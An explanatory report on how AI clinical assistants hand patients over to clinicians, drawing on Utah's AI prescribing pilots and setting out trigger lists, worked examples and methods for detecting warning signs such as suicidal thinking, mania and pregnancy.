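# When an AI clinical assistant must hand over to a clinician: warning signs, disclosure, consent and human review

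## What AI clinical assistants do and what a handover is

An AI clinical assistant is a computer system that talks with patients about their health. It may use their answers to advise them, judge how soon they need care, write up their history for a doctor, or act on a treatment, for instance by renewing a prescription. Most recent assistants run on large language models, the software behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, so patients can describe a problem in their own words instead of ticking boxes.

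Eventually a patient will tell such a system something that it should not deal with alone, such as pain spreading down the left arm, thoughts of suicide, or a pregnancy that makes a familiar drug dangerous. A clinician then has to take over. A handover is the transfer of the case from the AI to a named human or service that takes responsibility for it. Company and government documents often call this escalation. An assistant that ends a chat with "please see a doctor if this gets worse" has not handed over the case, because nobody has been told about the patient or taken responsibility for them.

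### Who stands behind the assistant

Consumer chatbots have no clinician to take over a conversation, so strictly speaking they cannot hand over. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026. If a user describes crushing chest pain, such a chatbot can at most tell them to call an ambulance, and it cannot find out whether they did. Its safety depends on how plainly it words the advice and whether a frightened person follows it.

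Other assistants belong to a clinic or a telehealth service. Amazon One Medical's Health AI serves the patients of a primary-care company that employs its own clinicians. Doctronic, a startup, runs a nationwide telehealth platform that routes patients to physicians after an AI consultation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. These assistants have clinicians to hand cases to, so the difficulties are practical, such as whether a clinician is on duty at three in the morning and sees what the patient has already typed. The most urgent cases still need an ambulance, since a doctor on a video call cannot treat a heart attack.

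In history-taking before a visit, the assistant interviews a patient who already has an appointment and gives the clinician a summary. A clinician will see this patient anyway, so a handover changes the timing. If a woman with a Thursday appointment reports on Monday night that one side of her face has gone numb, the system has to reach someone that night, because a summary in Thursday's file would come too late.

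The last group may act on prescriptions. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes Doctronic's version. The patient picks a drug from a list of earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions, and if the AI finds a refill appropriate, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. In such a system, a handover means that the AI does not renew the prescription and a physician decides instead. This protects the patient from a wrong renewal but can delay a needed one, which is not a risk with advice-only systems. A patient with two blood-pressure tablets left may run out while the case waits in a queue.

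These categories describe services, and one company can run several. Doctronic, for example, falls under two. The same language model could be used in all four, and a good score on a medical test would not show whether anyone responds when the model hands over a case.

### The working vocabulary

**Triage** is sorting patients by how soon they need care. A nurse who takes a man with chest pain ahead of a man with a sprained ankle is doing triage. The two kinds of error are under-triage, such as telling the man with chest pain to book an appointment for next week, and over-triage, such as sending the man with the sprained ankle to hospital by ambulance.

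A **red flag** is a symptom, answer or circumstance that suggests a patient may have a dangerous condition or be unsafe to treat without a clinician. For example, back pain is common and mostly harmless, but if the patient also has new difficulty passing urine, something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine.

A **trigger** is a written condition that makes the system hand over, for example "if the patient reports back pain and new trouble passing urine, hand over." It is a rule in the system, whereas a red flag is a fact about the patient. Many failures happen when a red flag doesn't set off a trigger, either because no rule covers the symptom or because the patient describes it in words that the software does not match to the rule. Some triggers, such as a patient's request for a human, have nothing to do with symptoms.

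A **hard stop** is a trigger that the system cannot continue past, even if the rest of the conversation is reassuring. Legion Health, which has Utah's permission to renew psychiatric prescriptions by AI, must pass a patient to a clinician immediately if its system detects suicidal thinking, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A softer trigger might let the system ask a question or two first, such as how long a cough has lasted.

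Three measures describe how well handover works. To see how they relate, suppose 1,000 patients ask an assistant to renew a prescription, and 50 of them need a clinician. The assistant hands over 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 who don't need one.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of cases needing a handover that the system hands over: 45 / 50 = 90%. One of the five misses might be a patient on a blood thinner who mentioned black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and got the renewal anyway.
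- **Specificity** is the share of cases not needing a handover that the system leaves alone: 855 / 950 = 90%. A patient with a mild, familiar headache whose renewal goes through without a doctor counts towards it.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of handovers that were needed: 45 / (45 + 95), or about 32%. A physician who opens all 140 cases finds that roughly two in three, many of them headaches like that one, did not need her.

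The third figure is lower than the first two suggest because most patients are well, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are true cases. It falls further as dangerous cases get rarer. It is also the easiest of the three to observe, since somebody looks at every handover. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, from state data, that reviewing physicians judged 69% of Doctronic's escalations appropriate in its first five months. Sensitivity takes more work to measure because someone has to go through the cases the system did not hand over.

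### The Utah pilots

Much of the detailed material on handovers comes from Utah, because the state publishes the agreements under which companies test AI clinical assistants there. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created within the state's Department of Commerce in May 2024, runs the testing programme. The programme is legally named the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, but nearly everyone calls it the sandbox. A company that wants to test a product there signs a regulatory mitigation agreement, which suspends the enforcement of named state rules for one AI product, for a limited time and on set conditions. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agreement must be signed by both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the field, which for health care is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

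Doctronic's agreement drew national attention. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the office had already made agreements in 2024 and 2025 with ElizaChat, for a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help in diagnosing certain dental conditions.

Software that issues prescriptions conflicts with rules written for licensed people, and the company and its clinicians could face discipline for using it. Under an agreement, the Division promises not to enforce specified provisions on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against the company and certain affiliated clinicians, but only for the service described. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the statutes involved in the newest agreements, which for a refill service are the pharmacy,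 nursing, medical, osteopathic and telehealth laws.

All other legal requirements still apply in full, including federal law, privacy law, disclosure law and the professional standard of care. A patient who is harmed can still sue. The published text of the Doctronic contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), preserves the remedies of users, third parties and every arm of the state except the Division itself. The office adds that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that companies must either insure themselves against AI-related malpractice or hold enough money to cover it. But according to TechTarget's summary of her commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing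 error injures someone.

Utah cannot settle the federal position either. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the open questions of whether such a system is a medical device, whether it needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before use, and whether federal law lets anything other than a licensed human prescribe. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot when Politico asked. A company with a signed Utah agreement therefore has the state's forbearance but, as far as the public record shows, no federal answer to these questions.

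The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists what each agreement must set out: how many people may use the product and who they are, the safeguards, the exact rule the state is adjusting, what the company must tell users, and what it must report. The document also gives the time limit, which is twelve months at first, with at most two extensions of twelve months each. The office can end an agreement at any time and stresses that signing one does not mean it endorses the product.

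Five companies hold relevant agreements. The table's Doctronic row draws on Becker's and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and the Legion Health row draws on the office's notes on that pilot. The other three rows combine the office's FAQ with accounts by Holland & Knight and ASCO AI in Oncology.

| Company | What the AI may do | What it may not do | Dates |
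|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 common drugs | Start a drug, change a treatment plan, handle controlled substances | Agreement October 2025; public announcement 6 January 2026; term to October 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants | Start a drug, change a dose, renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Twelve-month term; agreement later than Doctronic's |
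| August AI | Renew maintenance drugs for stable adults for 30, 60 or 90 days | Start a drug, change a dose, renew controlled substances | Announcement 5 October 2026; not yet running on 8 October |
| Nolla Health | Assess mild to moderate acne from facial photographs; issue first and repeat prescriptions for creams and gels | Prescribe oral drugs, treat severe acne, treat anyone under 18 | Launch September 2026; announcement 5 October 2026; end date 5 October 2027 |
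| Expect Fitness | Assess women's pelvic-floor problems and draft home exercise plans | Go beyond screening, conservative exercises and related care tools | Announcement 5 October 2026; not yet running on 8 October |

The office separates the three refill pilots from those of Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, which it calls care pathway pilots. In a refill, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and the AI has to detect whether anything has changed since. Nolla's system makes the first assessment itself, so if it mistakes another condition for acne, there is no earlier human judgement to fall back on. Every pilot starts with licensed clinicians checking the AI's work before it takes effect, and the checks become lighter only if the results are good enough. About three months in, every Doctronic request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation, according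 to the office's status note, although press accounts had described the system as working without physicians.

Sources date Doctronic's start from different events. Utah's AI policy office signed its agreement with the company in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Becker's, citing Politico, reports that the first renewals were in December, and TechTarget dates the launch to January 2026.

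Doctronic's twelve-month term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted an extension. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company requests an extension in an annual report due by the end of the eleventh month, which would have been September for Doctronic. On 24 October 2026, the office's FAQ still listed the term as October 2025 to October 2026 and described any continuation as the office's decision, without stating an outcome. The pilot may have stopped, or it may be continuing under a decision the office has not yet posted.

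On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on physician licensing, asked the office to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the complaint, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The state kept the pilot running. The board has since set up a working group on AI, and the office now takes new proposals to it before approving them.

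### Three design questions

Anyone who builds or judges such a system has to settle three questions. The first is when the AI must stop, which means deciding which triggers to use, how the software will recognise them in ordinary speech, how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, and who takes over the case afterwards.

Patients need disclosure, meaning that someone tells them they are dealing with an AI and what it can and cannot do. They may also be owed opt-in consent, meaning that the AI stays out of their care unless they actively accept it.

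In its pilots, Utah's office lets patients insist on a human at any point, without giving a reason. A consumer chatbot cannot offer the same guarantee because it has no clinician available to take over.

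## Choosing the warning signs that force a handover

Clinicians and engineers should write the list of warning signs that trigger a handover before patients use the assistant. Each entry needs to state the condition, a question likely to reveal it, how quickly someone must respond, and why the entry exists. Without the reason, an engineer who later wants fewer false alarms cannot tell which entries are safe to make less sensitive.

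### Six groups of triggers

Triggers fall into six groups, which differ mainly in who should take the case and what happens to the patient in the meantime.

Patients with signs of a possible emergency, such as chest pain, sudden weakness on one side of the body or throat swelling after a new drug, are referred to an ambulance service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says emergency care is outside the scope of every Utah pilot, but a patient renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets can still be having a stroke. Even an assistant with a narrow task therefore needs these triggers, and they must work throughout the conversation because the patient may mention a symptom while answering a question about something else.

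Danger to self or others needs to be handled separately because the patient may be physically well and may not want an ambulance. Someone with passing thoughts of suicide needs to talk to a clinician at once, but someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance.

For a service that renews prescriptions, the largest group is changes that make a routine action unsafe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic requires eight checks before a renewal:

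- the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- new side effects
- interactions with other medicines and supplements
- recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

A surprising answer to any of these could justify a handover, but the agreement does not specify which answers count.

Mismatched identity or records could give a patient somebody else's drug or an old dose. Doctronic's patients verify their identity through an outside company and photograph an old label or pill bottle, and the software checks that the names match. It then queries Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions between American prescribers and pharmacies. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.

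Under the signed agreement, if an identity check fails, the system tells the patient that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. But the office's FAQ lists an identity mismatch among the events that make a prescribing tool stop and hand the case to a person. A woman whose old label carries her maiden name might therefore expect to reach a clinician but be referred to technical support instead.

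Requests outside the permitted scope include a new drug, a higher dose or a controlled substance. These requests often contain clinically important information, even though they look administrative. For example, a patient who asks for more of an antidepressant may be getting worse. The assistant should therefore pass the request to a clinician rather than just refuse it.

Designers should take the scope from the contract. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, regulators describe the Doctronic pilot as excluding medications for pain management. But the drug list in the signed agreement includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, and gives pain as one of their uses. The regulators may have meant opioids, but an engineer working from their description would block drugs that the contract allows. The list also changes, and the office's FAQ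 records the later removal of butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

The last group of warning signs is concerns raised by a person, usually a pharmacist. Doctronic must label its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can send any of them to a company physician. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, explains that pharmacists know what other drugs they have dispensed to the patient and can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, which Doctronic's system cannot do.

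Nau also points out that the doctor who originally prescribed the drug may never learn of the renewal unless she looks for it, so she may have no chance to object. The Doctronic agreement gives pharmacists and patients a way to call in a physician but gives none to the original prescriber or a worried relative.

### Legion Health's list

Legion Health's service renews only psychiatric drugs, and its agreement is more specific. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), the signed agreement requires escalation for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, mania or hypomania (a milder form of mania), changes related to pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, and mismatches of identity or prescription. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a human.

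The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the hard stops omits worsening symptoms and mismatches. So does its web page on the pilot, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, though that page gives only examples. A system built from the summary might therefore renew the same tablets for a patient whose depression was getting worse but who had no thoughts of suicide.

Suicidal thinking in someone already on an antidepressant suggests that the treatment is failing. A new supply may also give the patient the means to overdose, and some drugs on Legion's list, such as venlafaxine, are more dangerous in overdose than others.

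Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, with little need for sleep and often reckless behaviour. It matters before an antidepressant renewal because people with bipolar disorder often first see a doctor when they are depressed, and the doctor may diagnose ordinary depression. An antidepressant taken alone can trigger or worsen mania in some of these patients. Signs of mania are therefore a reason to doubt both the drug and the diagnosis. Mania is also easy to miss because a patient becoming manic may feel wonderful and say the medicine is working, so it is more useful to ask about sleep.

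A patient who becomes pregnant may not need to stop taking paroxetine. Some studies link its use in early pregnancy with heart defects in the baby, but stopping an antidepressant can bring the depression back, which also carries risks for mother and child. A clinician needs to weigh these risks with the patient. If the assistant blocks the renewal and leaves her without tablets, her treatment stops before that discussion takes place.

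Severe side effects include seizures and abnormal bleeding, and another dose could make them worse. Worsening symptoms may mean that the dose or drug is wrong, or that the patient has a different illness, such as an underactive thyroid.

Legion's agreement also keeps whole classes of drugs away from the AI, which removes the need for many triggers:

- Lithium is toxic at levels not far above the useful dose, so patients need blood tests.
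- Valproate can cause serious birth defects.
- Clozapine can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells.
- Benzodiazepines cause dependence, and stopping them suddenly can cause seizures.
- Antipsychotics can raise blood sugar and cause movement disorders that a chat may not reveal.

The agreement excludes any other drug that needs new laboratory work or heart monitoring before it can be safely renewed. Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026), citing The Verge, adds that patients must be stable and not have had a psychiatric hospital stay in the past twelve months. The risk of relapse and suicide is high in the months after discharge.

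Doctronic may renew several of the same antidepressants, including sertraline, fluoxetine and escitalopram. Its agreement requires automatic escalation when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication of the drug. It does not mention suicidal thinking or mania. Doctronic's software may well check for mania, but the agreement does not require this. Two Utah patients taking the same drug can therefore have different written protections depending on which company they use.

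### Nolla Health's exclusions

Most of Nolla Health's triggers concern who may use its acne service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists patients under 18, severe or nodulocystic acne, pregnancy and breastfeeding, known contraindications (reasons a patient should not have a drug) and organ impairment.

Nodulocystic acne forms deep, painful lumps that often scar. Creams rarely control it, and the usual treatments are oral drugs that the AI is not allowed to prescribe. The cut-off for handover is a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, which doctors usually score in whole numbers from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). This suggests that the software produces fractional scores, so a small error in reading a photograph could move a patient across the cut-off.

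The pregnancy exclusion is there because of the drugs on offer. Tretinoin is a retinoid, and retinoids cause severe birth defects when taken by mouth. Little of the cream enters the blood, but doctors generally avoid it in pregnancy because acne treatment can wait or something else may work. Azelaic acid, also on Nolla's list, is a common alternative. A clinician can switch the patient to it, so a handover helps the patient more than a refusal.

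The contraindication rule covers cases such as a history of colitis (inflammation of the bowel), which rules out clindamycin because even the form applied to the skin has occasionally caused severe colitis. Organ impairment can change how the body clears a drug, although this matters less for creams than for tablets. The age limit excludes a large share of people with acne, but treating minors raises questions of parental consent, and a teenager's acne may progress quickly.

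The office says the system "automatically blocks or escalates" these patients, but those are different outcomes. A 16-year-old who is blocked can see a family doctor next month, but an adult with deep cysts who is blocked may scar while he works out where to go. The contract should specify whether the system blocks or escalates for each exclusion. None of the listed exclusions would apply to a patient who has something other than acne, such as a hot, spreading infection near the eye. An assistant that makes the first diagnosis also needs handover triggers for conditions that resemble the one it treats.

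### How clinicians build red-flag lists

Clinicians usually start with the diagnoses they must not miss, then identify the symptoms a patient could report. For example, nerve pressure in the lower back can permanently damage bladder control, so the warning signs for back pain include trouble passing urine and numbness around the groin.

Telephone triage turns such lists into a fixed order of questions. Many American nurse lines use protocols by the physicians Barton Schmitt and David Thompson. The nurse picks the protocol for the main complaint and asks about the most dangerous signs first, and the first yes determines how soon the patient needs care. If a caller has a headache, the nurse asks about confusion and a stiff neck before asking whether painkillers help.

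Cancer services in Britain use a scheme from the United Kingdom Oncology Nursing Society (UKONS) that grades a patient's symptoms as red, amber or green. Red symptoms need urgent assessment, a single amber symptom needs review within 24 hours, and green symptoms need only advice. Some symptoms are automatically red, while nurses grade others against written severity thresholds.

Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026) applied the scheme to 20 invented patients in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*. Three specialists graded 12 patients red, five amber and three green, and agreed on every grade. Patients with a high fever, no urine output or a mouth too sore to eat were red. Mild tingling in the hands and feet was amber, and mild tiredness that improved with rest was green. The right warning signs depend heavily on the patients a list covers. For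 example, chemotherapy can leave a patient with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, so a fever that a healthy adult could treat at home may kill her within a day.

Combinations of warning signs also matter. One patient's breathlessness and disorientation were each rated amber, and the specialists moved her to red because she had both. An assistant cannot apply a rule like this if it checks each answer separately and does not keep earlier answers.

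When Psilopatis and colleagues gave the cases to three public AI tools, all three recommended urgent assessment for every red patient and made their mistakes on less urgent cases. None set a 24-hour check for a patient with uncomplicated diarrhoea, and all three recommended same-day assessment for one whose tiredness kept her from work, although the specialists had rated both amber. The cases followed the UKONS headings closely and arrived complete, so the test was easier than a real call, where models can miss red flags that patients describe vaguely. Still, the results suggest that a written list needs its most careful wording for less urgent symptoms. The word "tired" needs a threshold, for example, while few people need a rule to know that anuria, the absence of urine, is urgent.

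### How much a single red flag predicts

Red flags have been studied most in back pain, where most of them predict serious disease poorly. In a 2009 study in *Arthritis & Rheumatism*, Nicholas Henschke and colleagues followed 1,172 people who sought primary care in Sydney for new back pain. About 80% had at least one red flag, but only 11 people (0.9%) had a serious disease of the spine, and eight of those had fractures. An assistant that handed over everyone with a red flag would have sent about 940 people to a clinician to find at most 11 cases, a positive predictive value of about 1%.

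Warning signs differ widely in how much they raise the chance of serious disease. Aron Downie and colleagues reviewed 14 studies for the *BMJ* in 2013. A history of cancer raised the chance of a spinal tumour to about 33%. Older age raised the chance of a fracture to only 9%, severe trauma to 11%, and long-term steroid use to 33%, although the plausible range for steroids was 10% to 67%. A list that treats age and a history of cancer as equal triggers ignores these differences.

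Combinations of warning signs are more informative than single signs. Suppose one patient in 200 has a fracture, and a certain sign multiplies the odds by ten. A patient with that sign has about a 5% chance of a fracture. If she also has a second, unrelated sign of the same strength, the chance is about 33%. Signs that tend to occur together add less, because the second partly repeats the first. In the Sydney study, fractures were concentrated among people with several of four features: being female, being over 70, significant trauma and prolonged steroid use. The study found only eight fractures, so a rule based on these features needed checking elsewhere before anyone relied on it.

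Tracking change over time helps for a similar reason. Sleeping five hours a night means little if a patient has always done so, but a patient who slept eight hours until last month and now sleeps four and feels full of energy may be entering a manic episode. An assistant can notice this only if it keeps the patient's earlier answers or asks the patient to compare the present with the past. For antidepressant renewals, this argument rests on clinical reasoning, with much less measured evidence than for back pain.

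A weak warning sign can still belong on the list. Among patients with back pain, new trouble passing urine is uncommon, and a missed case can disable someone for life, so handing over many false alarms may be justified. Age over 70 should usually lead the assistant to ask another question instead of handing over.

### Triggers that the law fixes

In some places, legislators have already decided where the AI must stop. California's AB 1979, in force from January 2027, bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence. On a plain reading, an assistant there could collect the answers for a renewal but could not approve it alone, so every approval would require a handover, even for patients with no red flags.

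AI use in therapy faces stricter rules. A 2025 Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but forbids them to let it conduct therapeutic conversations, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions and mental states. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states could prohibit an intake tool that infers suicidal thinking from a client's tone. A tool that asks a fixed question and passes the answer to the therapist seems legally safer, but it may miss more cases of suicidal thinking.

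Nevada's restrictions extend to public schools, which may not use AI to perform the mental-health duties of counsellors, psychologists or social workers, according to statutory text that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reproduces. The state must also write a policy for staff who use AI while counselling pupils, including a way to check the AI's accuracy.

A California bill, SB 903, takes a similar approach. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the April 2026 version would prohibit any person or company from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy, by AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The analysis recommended supporting the bill if it was amended.

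More rules are likely. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts over 280 bills on health AI in the first half of the year, of which 33 became law across 22 states, and seven states put requirements on consumer chatbots. Because the rules vary by state, a company that operates nationally needs to know where each patient is. It also needs a trigger for handing over when a conversation drifts beyond the assistant's scope. For example, someone renewing a sertraline prescription may start to talk about a divorce. If the assistant responds as a counsellor would, it may be doing work that the patient's state reserves for people.

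### A worked list for antidepressant renewals

The following list suits an assistant that renews antidepressants for stable adults. It adds a few triggers from general medical practice to Legion's. Each trigger also stops the renewal until a clinician decides. "Action blocked" marks cases where stopping the renewal is the main safeguard and nobody needs to see the patient that day.

| Trigger | Question that elicits it | Urgency | Reason |
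|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, or a suicide plan the patient intends to carry out | "Are you thinking about killing yourself? Do you have a plan, or have you already taken anything?" | Emergency service now | The patient may die before a clinician can call back |
| Fever with confusion, or stiff or jerking muscles | "Have you had a fever, felt confused, or had stiff or twitching muscles?" | Emergency service now | Possible serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction |
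| Seizure, fainting or chest pain today | "Have you fainted, had a seizure or had chest pain?" | Emergency service now | Bupropion can cause seizures and citalopram can disturb the heart rhythm; the cause may also be unrelated |
| Suicidal thoughts without a plan, or self-harm | "Have you thought you would be better off dead, or hurt yourself on purpose?" | Clinician now | Treatment may be failing, and the risk can rise quickly |
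| Thoughts of harming someone else | "Have you had thoughts of seriously hurting anyone?" | Clinician now; emergency service if the danger is immediate | Another person may need protection |
| Signs of mania | "Have you needed much less sleep than usual without feeling tired? Has anyone said you seem unlike yourself?" | Clinician now | The drug may be driving the episode, and the diagnosis may be wrong |
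| Pregnancy, breastfeeding or trying to conceive | "Are you pregnant, breastfeeding or trying for a baby?" | Clinician the same day | Both continuing and stopping carry risks |
| Worsening depression | "Compared with your last refill, is your mood better, the same or worse?" | Clinician the same day | Another month on the same dose may prolong the illness |
| A new medicine or supplement | "Have you started anything new, including antibiotics, painkillers or herbal remedies?" | Clinician the same day | Linezolid, an antibiotic, and St John's wort can raise serotonin dangerously |
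| A week or more without tablets | "How many doses have you missed in the past two weeks?" | Clinician the same day | Restarting at the full dose may be unwise, and the patient may have had a reason to stop |
| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year | "Have you stayed in hospital for your mental health in the past twelve months?" | Action blocked; clinician reviews | The patient is not yet reliably stable |
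| Mismatched name, drug or dose | Photograph of the label, checked against pharmacy records | Action blocked; a person resolves it | The drug may belong to someone else, or the dose may have changed |
| Request for a new drug or dose | "Do you want the same medicine at the same dose?" | Action blocked; clinician takes the request | Outside the AI's permission, and possibly a sign of worsening |
| Pharmacist's concern | A direct line for pharmacists | Action blocked until a physician answers | The pharmacist may know of other drugs or see the patient in person |

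A real list would need more detail for each drug. For example, bupropion is unsafe for people with a seizure disorder or a history of bulimia. The wording also needs testing with patients, because a confused person may not reliably answer "Have you felt confused?", and a relative may be typing for the patient.

A blocked renewal also needs a deadline for clinician review. Stopping paroxetine or venlafaxine suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and sensations like electric shocks, so a patient with a mismatched label and one day of tablets left needs help sooner than one with three weeks' supply. Before the assistant tells anyone that the renewal has stopped, it should ask how many tablets the patient has left.

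### Short fixed lists or broad judgement

Hard stops must be defined in writing before anyone can test them, and a short list is easy to test. For example, a tester can write fifty ways a patient might admit to suicidal thoughts, enter them into the system and count how many it misses. Regulators can use the same count. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires its care pathway pilots to show zero missed hard stops before physicians stop checking every prescription in advance. It also wants fixed, rules-based limits in any future proposal for new prescriptions.

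But a list covers only what its writers thought of. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist who told Drug Topics that he opposes AI renewals of psychiatric drugs, argued that patients may need a different treatment after "sudden extraordinary events", which a bot is unlikely to accommodate. A man whose wife died last week could pass every row of the table above, perhaps because he is numb and says he is no worse than before. A good clinician would hear about the death and take more time before deciding on treatment.

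Adding a trigger for every such event would recreate the back-pain problem, with most patients flagged and few in danger. Doctronic's contract instead uses broader conditions such as "clinical complexity", which could cover the bereaved man, a patient with three new diagnoses and many other cases that no list would contain. But the contract doesn't state the thresholds for these conditions, so an outside reviewer cannot tell whether a missed case broke the rule.

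Nurse lines have long combined written questions with the nurse's own judgement. The Schmitt-Thompson protocols include an entry for any call that sounds life-threatening to the nurse, whether or not the caller's symptoms match a written question. The same arrangement suits an AI assistant, provided that the model may hand over a case that no trigger covers but may not override a hard stop because, for example, the patient seems cheerful. This causes more false alarms, and nobody can predict how many before the system runs.

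The fixed list of warning signs should cover harms that cannot be undone, such as suicide or a drug reaction that kills within hours, and should be short enough for clinicians to justify each entry. The model can use its judgement to hand over other cases, and clinicians who review those handovers will see which signs are missing from the list. For example, if the model repeatedly hands over recently bereaved patients and the reviewing physicians repeatedly change their treatment, bereavement should be added to the list.

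## Detecting the warning signs in a conversation

A trigger protects a patient only if the software detects when the patient meets it. Someone having a heart attack may type "it feels like a belt round my chest" and never use the word "pain". An assistant can check for warning signs with fixed questions, keyword rules, a separate classifier or the language model's judgement. Each method misses different patients, so a service that renews prescriptions or tells people they can stay at home needs more than one.

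### Fixed questions and keyword rules

The most predictable method is to ask every patient the same questions and have ordinary program code check the answers. For example, the assistant asks "Are you pregnant, breastfeeding or trying for a baby?" and shows buttons for yes, no and not sure. The code follows a written rule that blocks the renewal and opens a case for a clinician unless the patient chooses no. The language model plays no part in the decision, so the same answer always has the same result, and an auditor can read the rule.

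Fixed questions bring out warning signs that patients would not think to mention. Few people who want more sertraline would volunteer that they now sleep four hours a night. But the questions miss any sign their writers did not ask about, and they depend on honest, careful answers. A patient who suspects he will lose his tablets if he answers "yes" has a reason to press "no", and someone on her sixth renewal may press "no" without reading the question.

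Keyword rules can detect warning signs that patients mention without being asked. The software searches every message for listed words and phrases, such as "chest pain" or "kill myself", and hands over to a clinician when it finds one. The search is quick and takes little computing power.

A warning-sign rule that searches for "chest pain" also matches "I have no chest pain". Programmers can make the software ignore a symptom that follows a negation such as "no" or "denies". NegEx, an algorithm that Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, does this for hospital discharge summaries, where doctors write in fairly regular phrases. Patients' wording is less regular. If an assistant asks whether the pain has eased and the patient types "no the chest pain is worse", a simple negation rule would discard the symptom and miss the emergency. It is safer to let the warning-sign rule fire even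 on a denied symptom and have the assistant ask directly whether the patient has it.

Keyword rules miss euphemisms such as "I don't want to be here any more", which contains no alarming word. A rule for "can't breathe" will also miss "cant breath" unless somebody anticipated the misspelling. The rules also flag harmless sentences, such as "this headache is killing me" or "my father had a stroke". Programmers can fix each case, but after a few hundred fixes nobody can predict what the list will do. Keyword rules therefore work best as a backup check for a small number of unmistakable phrases.

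### A separate classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. In a clinical assistant, it reads the patient's messages as they arrive and gives each one a label, such as "standard" or "emergency", or a score for how dangerous the message looks. It never talks to the patient. To build one, a team collects past conversations, asks clinicians to label them and trains a model on the labelled examples. The team then chooses the score above which the software hands over to a clinician.

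A good classifier can recognise "a belt round my chest" as a warning sign without having seen those words before, because it has learned from similar descriptions. It is less reliable at recognising dangers that were rare in its training examples. It can also miss a sign that the patient spreads over several messages. A man who writes "I've given the dog to my sister" and, ten minutes later, "I feel calm for the first time in months" may be preparing for suicide, though neither message is alarming alone. The classifier should therefore process the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives.

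Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes a classifier that sorts patients' queries into standard, high-risk and emergency tiers. The online health care company used it from June to August 2025, when it offered half of its patients an assistant built on GPT-4. Clinicians read every clinical conversation daily for seven weeks and judged that the classifier had sorted and routed 80% of queries appropriately. It also sent 65% fewer standard-risk queries straight to human staff.

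Included Health reports that the safeguard failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, and that the assistant still directed those patients to suitable care. Because the company doesn't say how many high-risk cases there were, the true miss rate could be well above or below that figure. The classifier was also trained on only 200 earlier patient chats. If one in twenty was high-risk, it learned from about ten high-risk examples. The daily review is the most reassuring safeguard, because clinicians read every conversation and can find patients the software failed to hand over.

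### The language model's own judgement

The language model that conducts the conversation can also trigger the handover. Developers give it an instruction such as "if the patient may be in danger, request a handover". When its output contains that request, program code stops the conversation and transfers the case. This method can detect combinations of warning signs that nobody listed, as well as unlisted circumstances such as a recent bereavement. The assistant can also ask a follow-up question to help determine whether a handover is needed.

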